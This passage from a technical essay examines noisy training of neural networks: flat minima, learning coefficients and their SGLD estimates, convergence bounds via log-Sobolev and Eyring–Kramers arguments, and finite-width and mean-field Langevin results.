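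Wide minima can also generalise poorly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and measured the size of each basin using only the small dataset's loss. Networks trained on more data had smaller basins and much better test accuracy. Networks trained with some deliberately wrong labels also had small basins, but they generalised badly. Sharp minima therefore included both the best and the worst solutions, and training on the small dataset found neither. However, when they varied only the batch size on a fixed dataset, larger basins did correspond to higher test accuracy.

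I think flatness does correlate with good generalisation in some comparisons, but the correlation is generally unreliable. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems, where there are no competing basins.

### Why network minima are not quadratic

The formula d/(2β) overestimates the excess loss of large networks. With a million weights and β = 50,000, it predicts an excess loss of 10, whereas a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a log loss of 2.3. The formula fails because the loss changes little or not at all along many directions in weight space. The ReLU rescaling gives one such direction for every hidden unit.

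Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with the rate at which low-loss volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the probability, under the reference distribution, of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For a quadratic loss these weights fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, for small ε,

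V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. The coefficient is d/2 for a quadratic minimum and at most d/2 otherwise. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂² the coefficient is 1, and for w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4. If ε falls by a factor of 16, the low-loss volume falls by a factor of 16 for the first loss and about 2 for the second.

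The excess loss follows from the derivatives of ln Z. With m = 1, the volume between ε and ε + dε is cλε^(λ−1) dε, so

Z ≈ exp(−βL₀) ∫ cλ ε^(λ−1) exp(−βε) dε = exp(−βL₀) × c Γ(λ+1) β^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here. Hence −ln Z = βL₀ + λ ln β + constant. Its first derivative gives a mean excess loss of λ/β, and its second gives a variance of λ/β². Setting λ = d/2 recovers the quadratic results. Watanabe works through a small network with three weights whose coefficient is 3/4 and not 3/2, which halves its loss floor.

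When the multiplicity m is above 1, the excess loss approaches λ/β slowly. For example, the loss a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If both weights have a Gaussian reference of standard deviation 2, the integral has a closed form, and the excess loss at β = 10,000 is about 0.43/β. The gap between this coefficient and 0.5 shrinks only as 1/ln β.

Watanabe's theorem for real data takes λ from the population loss, while the Gibbs distribution uses the training loss. He proves that the excess is λ/β to leading order when β is proportional to n/ln n (about 4,600 for 50,000 examples). He measures this excess from the training loss of the weights that minimise the population loss. The theorem keeps the model fixed as n grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network with many more weights than examples, whose training loss can fall far below that baseline.

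Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) tested the quadratic approximation in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*. They trained a network of 900 weights on 300 random points with random labels until the loss was almost zero, then ran the discretised Langevin equation from there at several temperatures. The mean loss was proportional to temperature, as the quadratic formula predicts, but the coefficient was 10 to 30 instead of d/2 = 450, as if only 20 to 60 of the 900 directions contributed. At β = 10,000, the excess loss would be between 0.001 and 0.003 instead of 0.045.

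Even those few directions were not quadratic. Their curvature at the weights the dynamics reached grew in proportion to the temperature, whereas a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. This happens because the logistic loss falls off like exp(−w) far from the decision boundary. The second derivative of exp(−w) is exp(−w) itself, so where the typical loss is proportional to temperature, the curvature is too. A loss that rises linearly with temperature is therefore weak evidence that a minimum is quadratic.

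### Estimating the learning coefficient with SGLD

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model, so Lau and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They start SGLD at the trained weights w\*, and replace the usual reference with a Gaussian centred on w\* so that the weights stay nearby. They set β = n/ln n, discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest and compute

λ̂ = β × (average loss − L(w\*)).

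This is the excess-loss formula solved for λ. The true coefficient, unlike curvature, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them and have known theoretical values. The estimates agreed well with theory for networks of up to 100 million weights. For ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. No true value is available for ResNet18, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than treating them as absolute numbers.

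In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) made the check stricter by constructing weights whose exact coefficient they could compute. They note that the earlier comparison used the smallest coefficient among all the minima, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient of the minimum actually sampled. Plain SGLD was unbiased on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. It also gave consistently low values at the most degenerate minima. SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range.

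They then tried a small transformer language model, where no exact value exists. When the step was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without any sign of trouble. No theorem rules this out. Standard convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the weights, and in a deep linear network it grows faster.

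*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses β = 30 for its transformers, a value chosen from a calibration sweep. At that temperature the sampler readily visits weights whose loss is 0.03 above the minimum. Using an estimate made there to predict the loss floor at β = 10,000 assumes that the volume of low-loss weights keeps shrinking at the same rate down to losses about 300 times smaller.

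If training hasn't reached a minimum, the sampler may find nearby losses below the baseline L(w\*), and the estimate of λ can be negative. Using Watanabe's results, one can instead divide the difference in mean loss between two temperatures by the difference in 1/β, which cancels the baseline. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) estimates λ as β² Var(L), which also needs no baseline.

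In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) finds two problems with the variance method in practice. The first is that minibatch noise inflates the measured variance, accounting for 77.5% of the total at one point in training on MNIST. Cai removes this part by evaluating the loss on several minibatches at the same weights. The second problem remains after this correction. On a slope with no curvature, the variance method returns β²h²‖∇L‖², where h is the width of the Gaussian that holds the weights near w\*, and the original method returns the same number with a minus sign. With β = 10,000, h = 0.001 and a gradient of length 0.1, the two estimates are +1 and −1.

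## How long does it take to reach the minimum, and what error remains?

The Gibbs distribution g describes the weights after endless training with full gradients and vanishingly small steps. Real runs stop after some number of steps k, take steps of finite size η and often use minibatches. Let pₖ be the distribution of the weights after k steps, p\* the distribution that the algorithm itself settles to, and L_min the lowest training loss. The average excess loss is then a sum of three parts:

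E_pₖ[L] − L_min = (E_pₖ[L] − E_p\*[L]) + (E_p\*[L] − E_g[L]) + (E_g[L] − L_min).

The first bracket comes from stopping early, and longer training shrinks it. The second is the bias from finite step size and minibatches. The last is the loss floor, which depends on the temperature but not on the algorithm.

Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 1 in each of 1,000 directions, β = 10,000, η = 0.001, and the average loss starts at 0.7. With full gradients, after 5,000 steps the first bracket is about 0.00003, the second is about 0.000025, and the floor is 0.05, so the floor makes up almost all of the error. When barriers separate the basins of the loss, the first bracket can instead remain the largest term for longer than any feasible training run.

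### Exponential convergence from a log-Sobolev inequality

The KL divergence from g falls at 1/β times the relative Fisher information, I(p‖g) = E_p[‖∇ln(p/g)‖²]. This alone gives no rate of convergence, because the information could be tiny while the divergence is still large. A log-Sobolev inequality excludes that case. The distribution g satisfies one with constant α > 0 if, for every distribution p,

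KL(p‖g) ≤ I(p‖g) / (2α).

Substituting this into the equation for the decay gives

d/dt KL(pₜ‖g) = −I(pₜ‖g)/β ≤ −(2α/β) KL(pₜ‖g),

and therefore

KL(pₜ‖g) ≤ exp(−2αt/β) KL(p₀‖g).

*Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019) gives the β = 1 case. If training starts from the reference distribution q, the initial divergence is βE_q[L] + ln Z, which is at most β times the initial average loss. Dividing by β bounds the excess free energy at time t by exp(−2αt/β) times the initial average loss.

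The value of α depends on the shape of the loss. In the convex case, a theorem of Bakry and Émery shows that g satisfies the inequality with constant α if the curvature of −ln g is at least α in every direction at every point. Weight decay adds 1/(βs²) to the curvature of the loss, so if the loss alone has curvature at least μ everywhere, then α = βμ + 1/s² and the rate 2α/β is 2μ + 2/(βs²). The first term doesn't contain β, so cooling hardly slows convergence on a strongly convex loss.

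Along a flat direction, μ is zero and only the weight decay remains. With s = 5 and β = 10,000, the guaranteed rate is 0.000008, so the divergence may take up to 125,000 units of time to fall by a factor of e, or 125 million steps at η = 0.001. If the loss is constant along the direction and the run starts from q, this slow rate does not matter, because q and g are already the same along it.

### Barriers make the constant exponentially small

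Suppose g has two basins with half of the probability in each. Let p be g restricted to one of them, with a smooth cutoff at the pass between them. Then KL(p‖g) is about ln 2. The ratio p/g is constant inside each basin, so the Fisher information comes only from the cutoff. If the pass is Δ higher than the bottom of the basin, the density there is smaller by a factor of exp(−βΔ), and the Fisher information is roughly this small too. Since the divergence stays near ln 2, the inequality can hold only if α is exponentially small in β.

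Physicists have long had a formula for the resulting waiting time, the Eyring–Kramers formula. Menz and Schlichting (2012), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, gave a new proof of it that also covers the log-Sobolev constant. For a loss with one deepest minimum, non-zero curvature at every critical point and a low temperature, the relaxation time is approximately

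(2π/|k_s|) × √(|det H_s| / det H_m) × exp(βΔ).

H_s and H_m are the Hessians at the pass and at the bottom of the shallower basin, k_s is the negative curvature at the pass, and Δ is the height of the pass above that bottom. With one weight, curvatures of size 1 and a barrier of 0.01, the formula gives:

| β | exp(βΔ) | Relaxation time | Steps at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 930 | 930,000 |
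| 1,000 | 22,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| 2,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The formula also gives the highest barrier that a run of a given length can cross. A million steps at η = 0.001 take 1,000 units of time, which is enough to cross barriers up to about 5/β, or 0.0005 at β = 10,000.

In high dimensions the square root also matters, because a narrow pass is hard to find. If the pass has twice the basin's curvature in 99 directions, the waiting time grows by a factor of 2^49.5, or about 8 × 10¹⁴, at any temperature.

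The relaxation time is β/ρ, where ρ is the Poincaré constant, also called the spectral gap. The Poincaré inequality is weaker than the log-Sobolev inequality and controls variances instead of KL divergences. Menz and Schlichting found that when one basin is deeper than the other by δ, the log-Sobolev constant can be smaller than ρ by a factor of up to about βδ/2, which is only 20 for δ = 0.01 and β = 4,000.

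A run converges quickly within the basin where it starts, then stays there, possibly forever. The loss curve looks flat during this time, so a plateau doesn't show that the weights have reached the Gibbs distribution.

### Low temperature without barriers

Low temperature alone does not cause the exponential slowdown. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, distinguish three cases:

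| Shape of the loss | Relaxation time at low temperature |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Roughly constant |
| Connected set of minima, no other basins | At most proportional to β |
| Separated minima | Exponential in β × barrier height |

Their main theorem covers losses whose minima form a connected set. One of their examples is the loss ‖w‖³/3 − ‖w‖²/2, which has a hill at the origin and is lowest at distance 1 from it. With one weight, the minima are −1 and 1, separated by a barrier of height 1/6, and the Eyring–Kramers formula gives a crossing time of about 10⁸ at β = 100. With two weights, the minima form a circle, and the weights can diffuse around the hill instead of climbing it. This takes about β units of time, which is 100 here.

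This case is relevant to large networks because experiments often find that their minima form connected sets. But the theorem assumes that the set of minima is bounded and that every critical point outside it is a local maximum. Neural networks have many saddle points, and in ReLU networks the rescaling symmetry makes the set of minima unbounded. The theorem therefore shows how connected minima could help, but does not establish that neural networks benefit from them.

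### The SGLD bound of Raginsky and colleagues, term by term

Raginsky and colleagues combined all of these errors in one bound for SGLD on non-convex losses. They assume that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, and weight decay can ensure the steep rise at large weights that they also need. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected population loss after k steps exceeds its lowest possible value by at most the sum of four terms:

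| Term | Source | As β rises |
|---|---|---|
| (β(β+d)²/ρ) × ε | Unfinished convergence and finite steps | Grows |
| (β(β+d)²/ρ) × b^(−1/4) ln(1/ε) | Minibatches of size b | Grows |
| (β+d)²/(ρn) | Generalisation gap | Grows |
| d ln(β+1)/β | Loss floor | Shrinks |

The user chooses the accuracy ε, and a smaller ε requires longer training. The step size must be at most (ε/ln(1/ε))⁴, which is below 0.000004 even for ε = 0.1. The number of steps must be of order β(d+β)/(ρε⁴), again up to logarithms.

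The minibatch term shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the batch size, so cutting it by a factor of 10 requires batches 10,000 times larger. It disappears with full gradients. Raginsky and colleagues suggest a batch size of at least 1/η. For the step size above, that is about 280,000 examples, more than many datasets contain.

Both of these terms contain β(β+d)²/ρ because the proof's bound on the distance between SGLD and the continuous diffusion grows in proportion to training time. Training must last long enough for the diffusion to approach g, which takes longer when ρ is smaller.

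The floor is the only term that improves with cooling. It equals d/(2β) times a logarithm, which resembles the quadratic floor but doesn't require a quadratic approximation. Like the quadratic floor, it is small for a network with a million weights only if β is in the millions. But ρ can shrink exponentially as β grows. The paper's general upper bound on 1/ρ is exp(β + d), up to constants in the exponent. The dependence on d disappears for some problems, but Raginsky and colleagues note that the exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima.

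They therefore suggest β of order ln n, which is about 11 for 50,000 examples if the constant is 1. The excess population loss then falls only as 1/ln n, and the number of steps is a power of n times an exponential in d. The bound is useless for realistic networks, but it shows clearly that the low temperature needed for a small error floor also makes convergence slow.

### Sharper estimates of the discretisation and minibatch bias

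In the earlier bound, η^(1/4) is multiplied by the training time kη, which reaches 1,000 after a million steps at η = 0.001 and keeps rising. This growth was an artifact of the proof. *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions* (Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues, 2019) bounds the Wasserstein distance between SGLD and g by a term that decays with training plus a constant times η^(1/4). Barriers can still slow convergence, because the decay rate is still a contraction rate of the diffusion.

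For full gradients, Vempala and Wibisono show that a log-Sobolev inequality and a gradient that changes at a rate of at most M are enough. With β multiplying the mean loss, and for η ≤ α/(4βM²), their bound is

KL(pₖ‖g) ≤ exp(−αηk/β) KL(p₀‖g) + 8ηβdM²/α.

The second term bounds the bias. In the quadratic example with 1,000 weights, the bound is 8, while the exact bias, which Vempala and Wibisono also derive for Gaussians, is about 0.00006. The bound is very loose here because it is of order η, while the exact bias is of order η².

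Under the bias bound, barriers also require smaller steps. If α falls, the step size must fall in proportion and the time needed rises in proportion to 1/α, so the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows like 1/α². A barrier that reduces α by a factor of 22,000 multiplies that number by about 5 × 10⁸.

Paulin and Whalley give the most recent estimate of the minibatch bias, for strongly convex losses only. Let the curvature of the loss plus weight decay lie between μ and M, and let e be the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient. In the notation used here, their bound on the long-run distribution of SGLD is

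√(βμ) W(p\*, g) ≤ 12ηM√d + min(½ηβ v₄², √(2ηβ) v₂),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, v₂² is the mean of ‖e‖² and v₄⁴ is the mean of ‖e‖⁴. Since 1/√(βμ) is the standard deviation of g along the least curved direction if the loss is quadratic, the left side measures the error in units of that width.

The first term on the right is the discretisation error, which in these units does not depend on temperature. The second is the minibatch error, which grows as the temperature falls because there is less injected noise to mask the minibatch noise. With d = 1,000, M = 1 and η = 0.001, the discretisation term is 0.38. If v₂ and v₄ are both 0.1, the minibatch term is 0.05 at β = 10,000 and 4.5 at β = 1,000,000, where minibatches could shift the distribution by several times its own width.

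The minimum in the bound reflects a real difference between kinds of noise. If the fourth moment is finite, the minibatch bias is proportional to η for small steps. If only the variance is bounded, the guarantee is of order √η. To show that this can't be improved in general, Paulin and Whalley constructed an error that is very large with a small probability p and zero otherwise. As p shrinks and the size of the error grows to keep the variance fixed, the bias approaches a value of order √η. A dataset in which a few examples have enormous gradients would produce this kind of noise, and one couldn't detect the problem from the variance alone.

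### What annealing can and cannot do

Annealing means raising β during training. It is meant to let the weights cross barriers while the temperature is high, then lower the loss floor as the temperature falls.

To find how slow the cooling must be, suppose β rises as (ln t)/c for some constant c. Crossing a barrier of height Δ takes about exp(βΔ) units of time, which equals t^(Δ/c) at time t. If c is larger than Δ, this is less than t, so the distribution can keep up with the falling temperature. But reaching a given β on this schedule takes exp(cβ) units of time, which is more than exp(Δβ), so slow annealing takes at least as long as waiting at the final temperature. For a barrier of 0.01 and β = 4,000, it takes more than 2 × 10¹⁷ units of time.

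Practical schedules cool much faster and lose the guarantee, but they still remove the error floor within whichever basin the weights occupy when crossing stops. In the earlier two-basin example, the basin that is deeper by 0.01 becomes more probable than the wide one only above β ≈ 3,470. If a barrier of 0.01 separates them, a run lasting 1,000 units of time stops crossing at around β = 500. The deep basin then has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so the run almost certainly ends at the bottom of the wide basin, with a loss 0.01 above the global minimum. Fast annealing therefore keeps the preference for wide basins from the temperature at which crossing stopped.

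### A convergence theorem without a log-Sobolev constant

The training loss can be close to its lowest value even if the full distribution has not reached g. For example, the weights may be stuck in one of many basins or still drifting along flat directions. Tsipory and colleagues use this to bound the average loss directly for networks of finite width.

The networks can have any fixed number of hidden layers, each with m units, and are trained by the Langevin diffusion with weight decay matched to the initialisation. The loss is half the mean squared error. Activations must be smooth, and those in the last hidden layer must also be bounded, so tanh qualifies and ReLU does not. The labels can be any bounded numbers, including random ones. The inputs must have equal norms and be sufficiently distinct.

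The proof follows the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an n × n matrix K that records how similarly the network responds to different examples. Its entry for examples i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ),

where f(x) is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the weights. If two examples have gradients of length 1 and K₁₂ = 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue of K is 0.01. Any change in the weights then moves both outputs almost equally, and the network can hardly fit different labels for them.

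Let rᵢ be the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ and let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of K. For this loss,

‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr/n² ≥ (2κ/n) L.

As long as κ stays above some positive value, gradient descent in continuous time reduces the loss exponentially, and no local minimum with positive loss can stop it. Most earlier proofs keep κ positive by showing that the weights barely move from their initial values, a regime called lazy training. This argument does not suit noisy training well, because the noise carries the weights far from those values.

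### How the noise keeps the kernel well conditioned

Instead of keeping each run near its starting point, Tsipory and colleagues control the distribution of the weights. The idea is easiest to see when the loss never exceeds some value L_max. The largest ratio of pₜ to g never rises during training, a relative of the second law. At the start pₜ equals q, and q/g is at most Z exp(βL_max). Since g/q is never more than 1/Z, at every later time

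pₜ/q = (pₜ/g)(g/q) ≤ exp(βL_max).

An event that is rare enough at initialisation therefore stays rare throughout training. For example, with β = 100 and L_max = 1, an event with initial probability e⁻²⁰⁰ has probability at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ at any point in training, no matter how far the weights move.

Squared loss has no upper limit, so the actual lemma uses averages over the initial distribution in place of L_max. For any non-negative function φ of the weights and any number a > 1,

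E_pₜ[φ] ≤ (E_q[exp(2(a−1)βL)])^(1/(2a)) × (E_q[φ^(a/(a−1))])^((a−1)/a).

Both factors on the right depend only on the initial distribution. Choosing a − 1 of order 1/β keeps the first factor moderate, but it also makes the exponent (a−1)/a on the second factor of order 1/β. So if φ is the indicator of an unwanted event, the probability of that event at any later time is at most a constant times its initial probability raised to a power of order 1/β.

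The event to exclude is a poorly conditioned kernel. Under the standard parameterisation, where the network has no extra scaling factors and initial weight variances shrink with layer width, κ is at least a constant times m at initialisation, except with probability at most exp(−c₁m/(n ln n)), where c₁ is a constant. Raising this probability bound to a power of order 1/β gives exp(−c₂m/(βn ln n)), which is small only if the width m is well above βn ln n, hence the width requirement. More injected noise means a smaller β, which strengthens the guarantee for the kernel and lowers the required width.

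### The rate and the floor

For networks that are wide enough and β at least of order n, the theorem states that

E[L(t)] ≤ (E[L(0)] − L_floor) exp(−c₃mt/n) + L_floor,

where c₃ is a constant. The exponent does not contain β. Unlike the rate from a log-Sobolev inequality, it doesn't deteriorate as the temperature falls, although a lower temperature requires a wider network. The factor m doesn't mean that wide networks need fewer steps, because the curvature of the loss also grows with m, and a discretised run must reduce its step size accordingly.

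A balance of two rates explains the size of the floor in shallow networks. The noise raises the average loss at a rate of (1/β)∇²L, and for squared loss

∇²L = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²f(xᵢ).

Each ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is of order m, so the first sum raises the loss at a rate of order m/β, while the gradient lowers it at a rate of order (m/n)L. These rates are equal when L is of order n/β, which does not depend on the width m. The quadratic formula gives a consistent result. Near a solution that fits all n examples, the squared loss curves in at most n directions, and each adds 1/(2β) to the average loss, for a total of at most n/(2β).

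The second sum gives a larger bound in deep networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and assuming that the input dimension is not too large, the results are:

| Parameterisation | Depth | Floor | β for a small floor | Width m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One hidden layer | n/β | n | n² |
| Standard | Deep | n²/β | n² | n³ |
| NTK (explicit scaling by width) | Either | n²/β | n² | n³ |

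Tsipory and colleagues call the n/β contribution unavoidable but do not say the same of n²/β. They also argue, based on generalisation, that no result of this kind can hold for arbitrary labels when β is below order n.

Unlike the floor of Raginsky and colleagues, this one does not depend on the number of weights d, which is a large improvement for networks with far more weights than examples. But the networks must still be very wide. With 1,000 examples, a target loss of 0.1 and all constants set to 1, a shallow network needs β = 10,000 and 10 million hidden units, and a deep one needs β = 10 million and 10 billion units in each layer.

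According to Tsipory and colleagues, proofs for noiseless gradient descent under the standard parameterisation need a width of about n^(5/3) in shallow networks and n² in deep ones, while their own analysis with noise needs n² and n³. The noiseless proofs also show that training reaches zero loss, but only by keeping the weights near their initial values. Two earlier proofs for deep networks trained with minibatches required widths of n¹⁷ and n²⁴. Tsipory and colleagues think their requirement for deep networks could be reduced, but that the gap between the noisy and noiseless widths for shallow ones is intrinsic to the method.

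### Switching the noise off

The loss has a floor only while noise is being added. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues prove that if the noise stops at a fixed time of order n/m, up to logarithmic factors, plain gradient descent in continuous time can then take the loss to zero. The noisy phase only has to reach weights where the loss is low and the kernel is well conditioned. A standard argument that the weights stay close to their starting point then applies, counting from the end of the noisy phase.

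Under the standard parameterisation, with β of order n and m of order n² up to logarithmic factors, the guarantee holds with probability approaching 1 as n grows, provided the input dimension is much smaller than √n. For 64-pixel images, this requires well over 4,000 examples.

This is annealing in a single step. It avoids the exponential waiting time because the network is wide enough that the weights never have to cross a barrier. A gradual schedule would require a new version of the lemma, because the distribution the diffusion approaches changes with the temperature.

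### The experiments and their limits

Tsipory and colleagues trained a tanh network with 160,000 hidden units and about 12 million weights on ten 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used the discretised update with η = 0.00001 and compared β = 100, 500 and 1,000 (10n, 50n and 100n) with infinite β, which means no noise. They ran five random seeds for each value of β.

The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. But n was 10 in every run, so the experiment tests only the dependence on β, not the factor of n. Many other theories, including the simple quadratic one, also predict a loss proportional to temperature. The smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix, built from the hidden units' activations, stayed away from zero throughout.

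The researchers also tested whether the noisy runs were lazy, meaning that the network kept behaving like a linear model around its initial weights. The theorem allows the weights to travel far, but it doesn't show that training stops being lazy. Under noise, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial directions. The weights of the linear model, trained with the same noise, stayed almost parallel to the network's, with a cosine distance of about one in a million. Yet at the higher noise levels the network reached a lower loss than the linear model. I read this as evidence that training was not fully lazy, though it doesn't show that the network learned useful features. The gradients turned faster in a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 units, but its width also differed, so it's hard to attribute this to depth.

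The theorem assumes continuous time, squared loss and injected noise that is equal in all directions, so it does not cover finite steps, logistic loss or minibatch noise. It also fails when the network's output is an average over its hidden units, the scaling behind the mean-field limit. With that scaling, the error floor contains a term that stays small only if β is at least of order nm, while the kernel argument needs m to be at least of order βn. These conditions cannot both hold for any dataset with more than a few examples.

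## What changes when the network is very wide?

A network with one hidden layer can average the outputs of its m hidden units instead of summing them. The finite-width theorem of Tsipory and colleagues fails under this scaling, but a separate theory covers it and becomes simpler as m grows. That theory replaces the list of weights with the distribution of the neurons' weights. In this description, called the mean-field limit, training becomes a convex problem, and the guaranteed speed of convergence depends on a temperature per neuron, τ = m/β, rather than on β itself.

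### A network as a distribution of neurons

Let θⱼ be the D weights that belong to hidden unit j, so that d = mD, and let ψ(x, θⱼ) be that unit's output for input x. The network computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ ψ(x, θⱼ).

Reordering the units doesn't change the network's output, so the output depends only on the distribution of the θⱼ. With infinitely many units, this distribution can be any probability distribution ν, and the output becomes f(x) = E_ν[ψ(x, θ)].

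The output is linear in ν, and the squared and logistic losses are convex functions of the output, so the training loss L(ν) is convex in ν, though generally not in the weights. Suppose ψ = θ², the target output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. A neuron at either θ = 1 or θ = −1 fits the target, but one at the midpoint θ = 0 has an output of 0 and a loss of ½. If we mix the two solutions instead of averaging their weights, with half of the neurons at 1 and half at −1, the average output is still 1 and the loss is zero.

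Convexity in ν does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum. The neurons move continuously, so probability can't vanish from one region and reappear in another. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) give an example in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They trained 800 neurons to separate two Gaussian classes in 320 dimensions, using an activation that first falls and then rises. Two runs differed only in the scale of the initial weights, but one ended at a low loss and the other at a high loss. The equation for infinitely many neurons predicted both outcomes, so adding neurons would not have helped.

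Injected noise removes this obstacle because it carries some neurons into every region, but it also adds an entropy term to the quantity that training minimises.

### Two free energies

The free energy in the earlier sections belongs to a distribution p over all d weights of the network. The mean-field limit has its own free energy, for a distribution ν over the D weights of one neuron:

F₁(ν) = L(ν) + τ KL(ν‖q₁),

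where q₁ is the Gaussian of variance s² from which each neuron starts. To connect the two, draw the m neurons independently from ν and call the resulting distribution over whole networks νᵐ. Its KL divergence from the reference distribution is m KL(ν‖q₁), and dividing by β = m/τ gives τ KL(ν‖q₁). The average loss exceeds L(ν) slightly because a finite average fluctuates. For half the squared error,

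F(νᵐ) = F₁(ν) + v/(2m),

where v is the variance of ψ between neurons, averaged over the training inputs. The two free energies therefore agree as m grows, provided that τ stays fixed and β rises in proportion to m.

A model with one weight per neuron shows what happens when β stays fixed instead. Let ψ = θ, with a target output of 1 and s = 1. The minimiser of F₁ is a Gaussian with mean 1/(1 + τ) and variance 1. Cooling moves its mean towards 1 but does not narrow it, since the loss depends only on the average. For β = 10,000, the Gibbs distribution over all m weights gives:

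| Hidden units m | τ = m/β | Average output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.0042 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.413 |

The widest network has learned almost nothing, although β is the same in every row. Each neuron affects the output by only 1/m, so the data influence it weakly and noise dominates. With 1,000 units, fluctuations account for only 0.00005 of the loss, and the remaining 0.0041 comes from the entropy term, which keeps the average output below its target. In this scaling, Tsipory and colleagues need β of at least order nm for a small loss floor, which means a neuron temperature of at most order 1/n.

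### The noisy SGD result of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen

Mei and colleagues analyse SGD that uses each training example once. L is then the population loss, and the number of steps equals the number of examples. For a new example (x, y), their update of neuron j is

θⱼ ← θⱼ + 2η(y − f(x)) ∇ψ(x, θⱼ) − 2ηc θⱼ + √(2ητ) ξⱼ,

where c is a fixed weight-decay coefficient. (They write 1/β for τ, so their β is an inverse temperature per neuron.) As m grows and η shrinks, the distribution of neurons approaches the solution of

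∂ν/∂t = 2∇·(ν∇(V + c‖θ‖²/2)) + 2τ∇²ν.

For a general loss, V is

V(θ; ν) = E[ℓ′(f(x), y) ψ(x, θ)],

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and the average is over examples. V is the rate at which L changes when we add a little probability at θ. It depends on ν through f, so each neuron moves in a landscape that all the neurons shape together. In an ordinary Langevin diffusion the landscape is fixed.

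The printed update and the printed equation do not match. Noise of variance 2ητ per step has variance 2τ per unit of time, and half of this variance multiplies ∇²ν, as in the derivation of the Fokker–Planck equation. The last term should therefore be τ∇²ν. The formal convergence theorem uses both the update and the equation unchanged, and the supplement repeats the mismatch in its continuous-time version. A follow-up paper, *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019), also repeats it. The mismatch can be fixed by changing the noise to √(4ητ), or by keeping the update and halving the temperature in the free energy. For example, a run of the printed update with τ = 0.1 settles at a neuron temperature of 0.05. The convergence argument holds with either correction.

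The free energy for the equation as printed is L plus the weight-decay penalty minus τ times the entropy of ν, where L is half the squared error. Mei and colleagues prove that this free energy has a unique minimiser and that ν converges to that minimiser from any starting distribution with finite free energy. For a finite network, they show that if τ is at most a constant divided by D, then with high probability noisy SGD comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest regularised loss after T/η steps.

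Convergence is "independent of width" in the sense that the time T does not depend on the number of neurons, but T can still be very long. It depends on the data, the temperature and D, and the proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with D. The required width also contains a factor exp(C₀T), where C₀ is a constant, so the width is doubly exponential in D if T is exponential in D.

### The entropy sandwich and the exponential rate

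The theorem gives no rate of convergence in terms of the temperature. Two independent papers supplied one with almost the same proof: Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. With weight decay matched to the initialisation, each neuron follows

dθ = −∇V(θ; νₜ) dt − (τ/s²) θ dt + √(2τ) dB,

where νₜ is the distribution of θ itself. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* gave this equation its name and proved convergence, also without a general rate.

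The proof compares ν with the distribution that the neurons would reach if the landscape V stopped changing:

ν̂(θ) ∝ q₁(θ) exp(−V(θ; ν)/τ).

This is the local Gibbs distribution at ν, which Nitanda and colleagues call the proximal Gibbs distribution. The minimiser ν\* is its own local Gibbs distribution.

Because L is convex, it lies above its tangent at ν. For any other distribution π,

L(π) ≥ L(ν) + ∫ V(θ; ν) (π − ν) dθ.

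Now add τ KL(π‖q₁) to both sides and replace V by −τ ln(ν̂/q₁) plus a constant. The result is

F₁(π) ≥ F₁(ν) + τ KL(π‖ν̂) − τ KL(ν‖ν̂).

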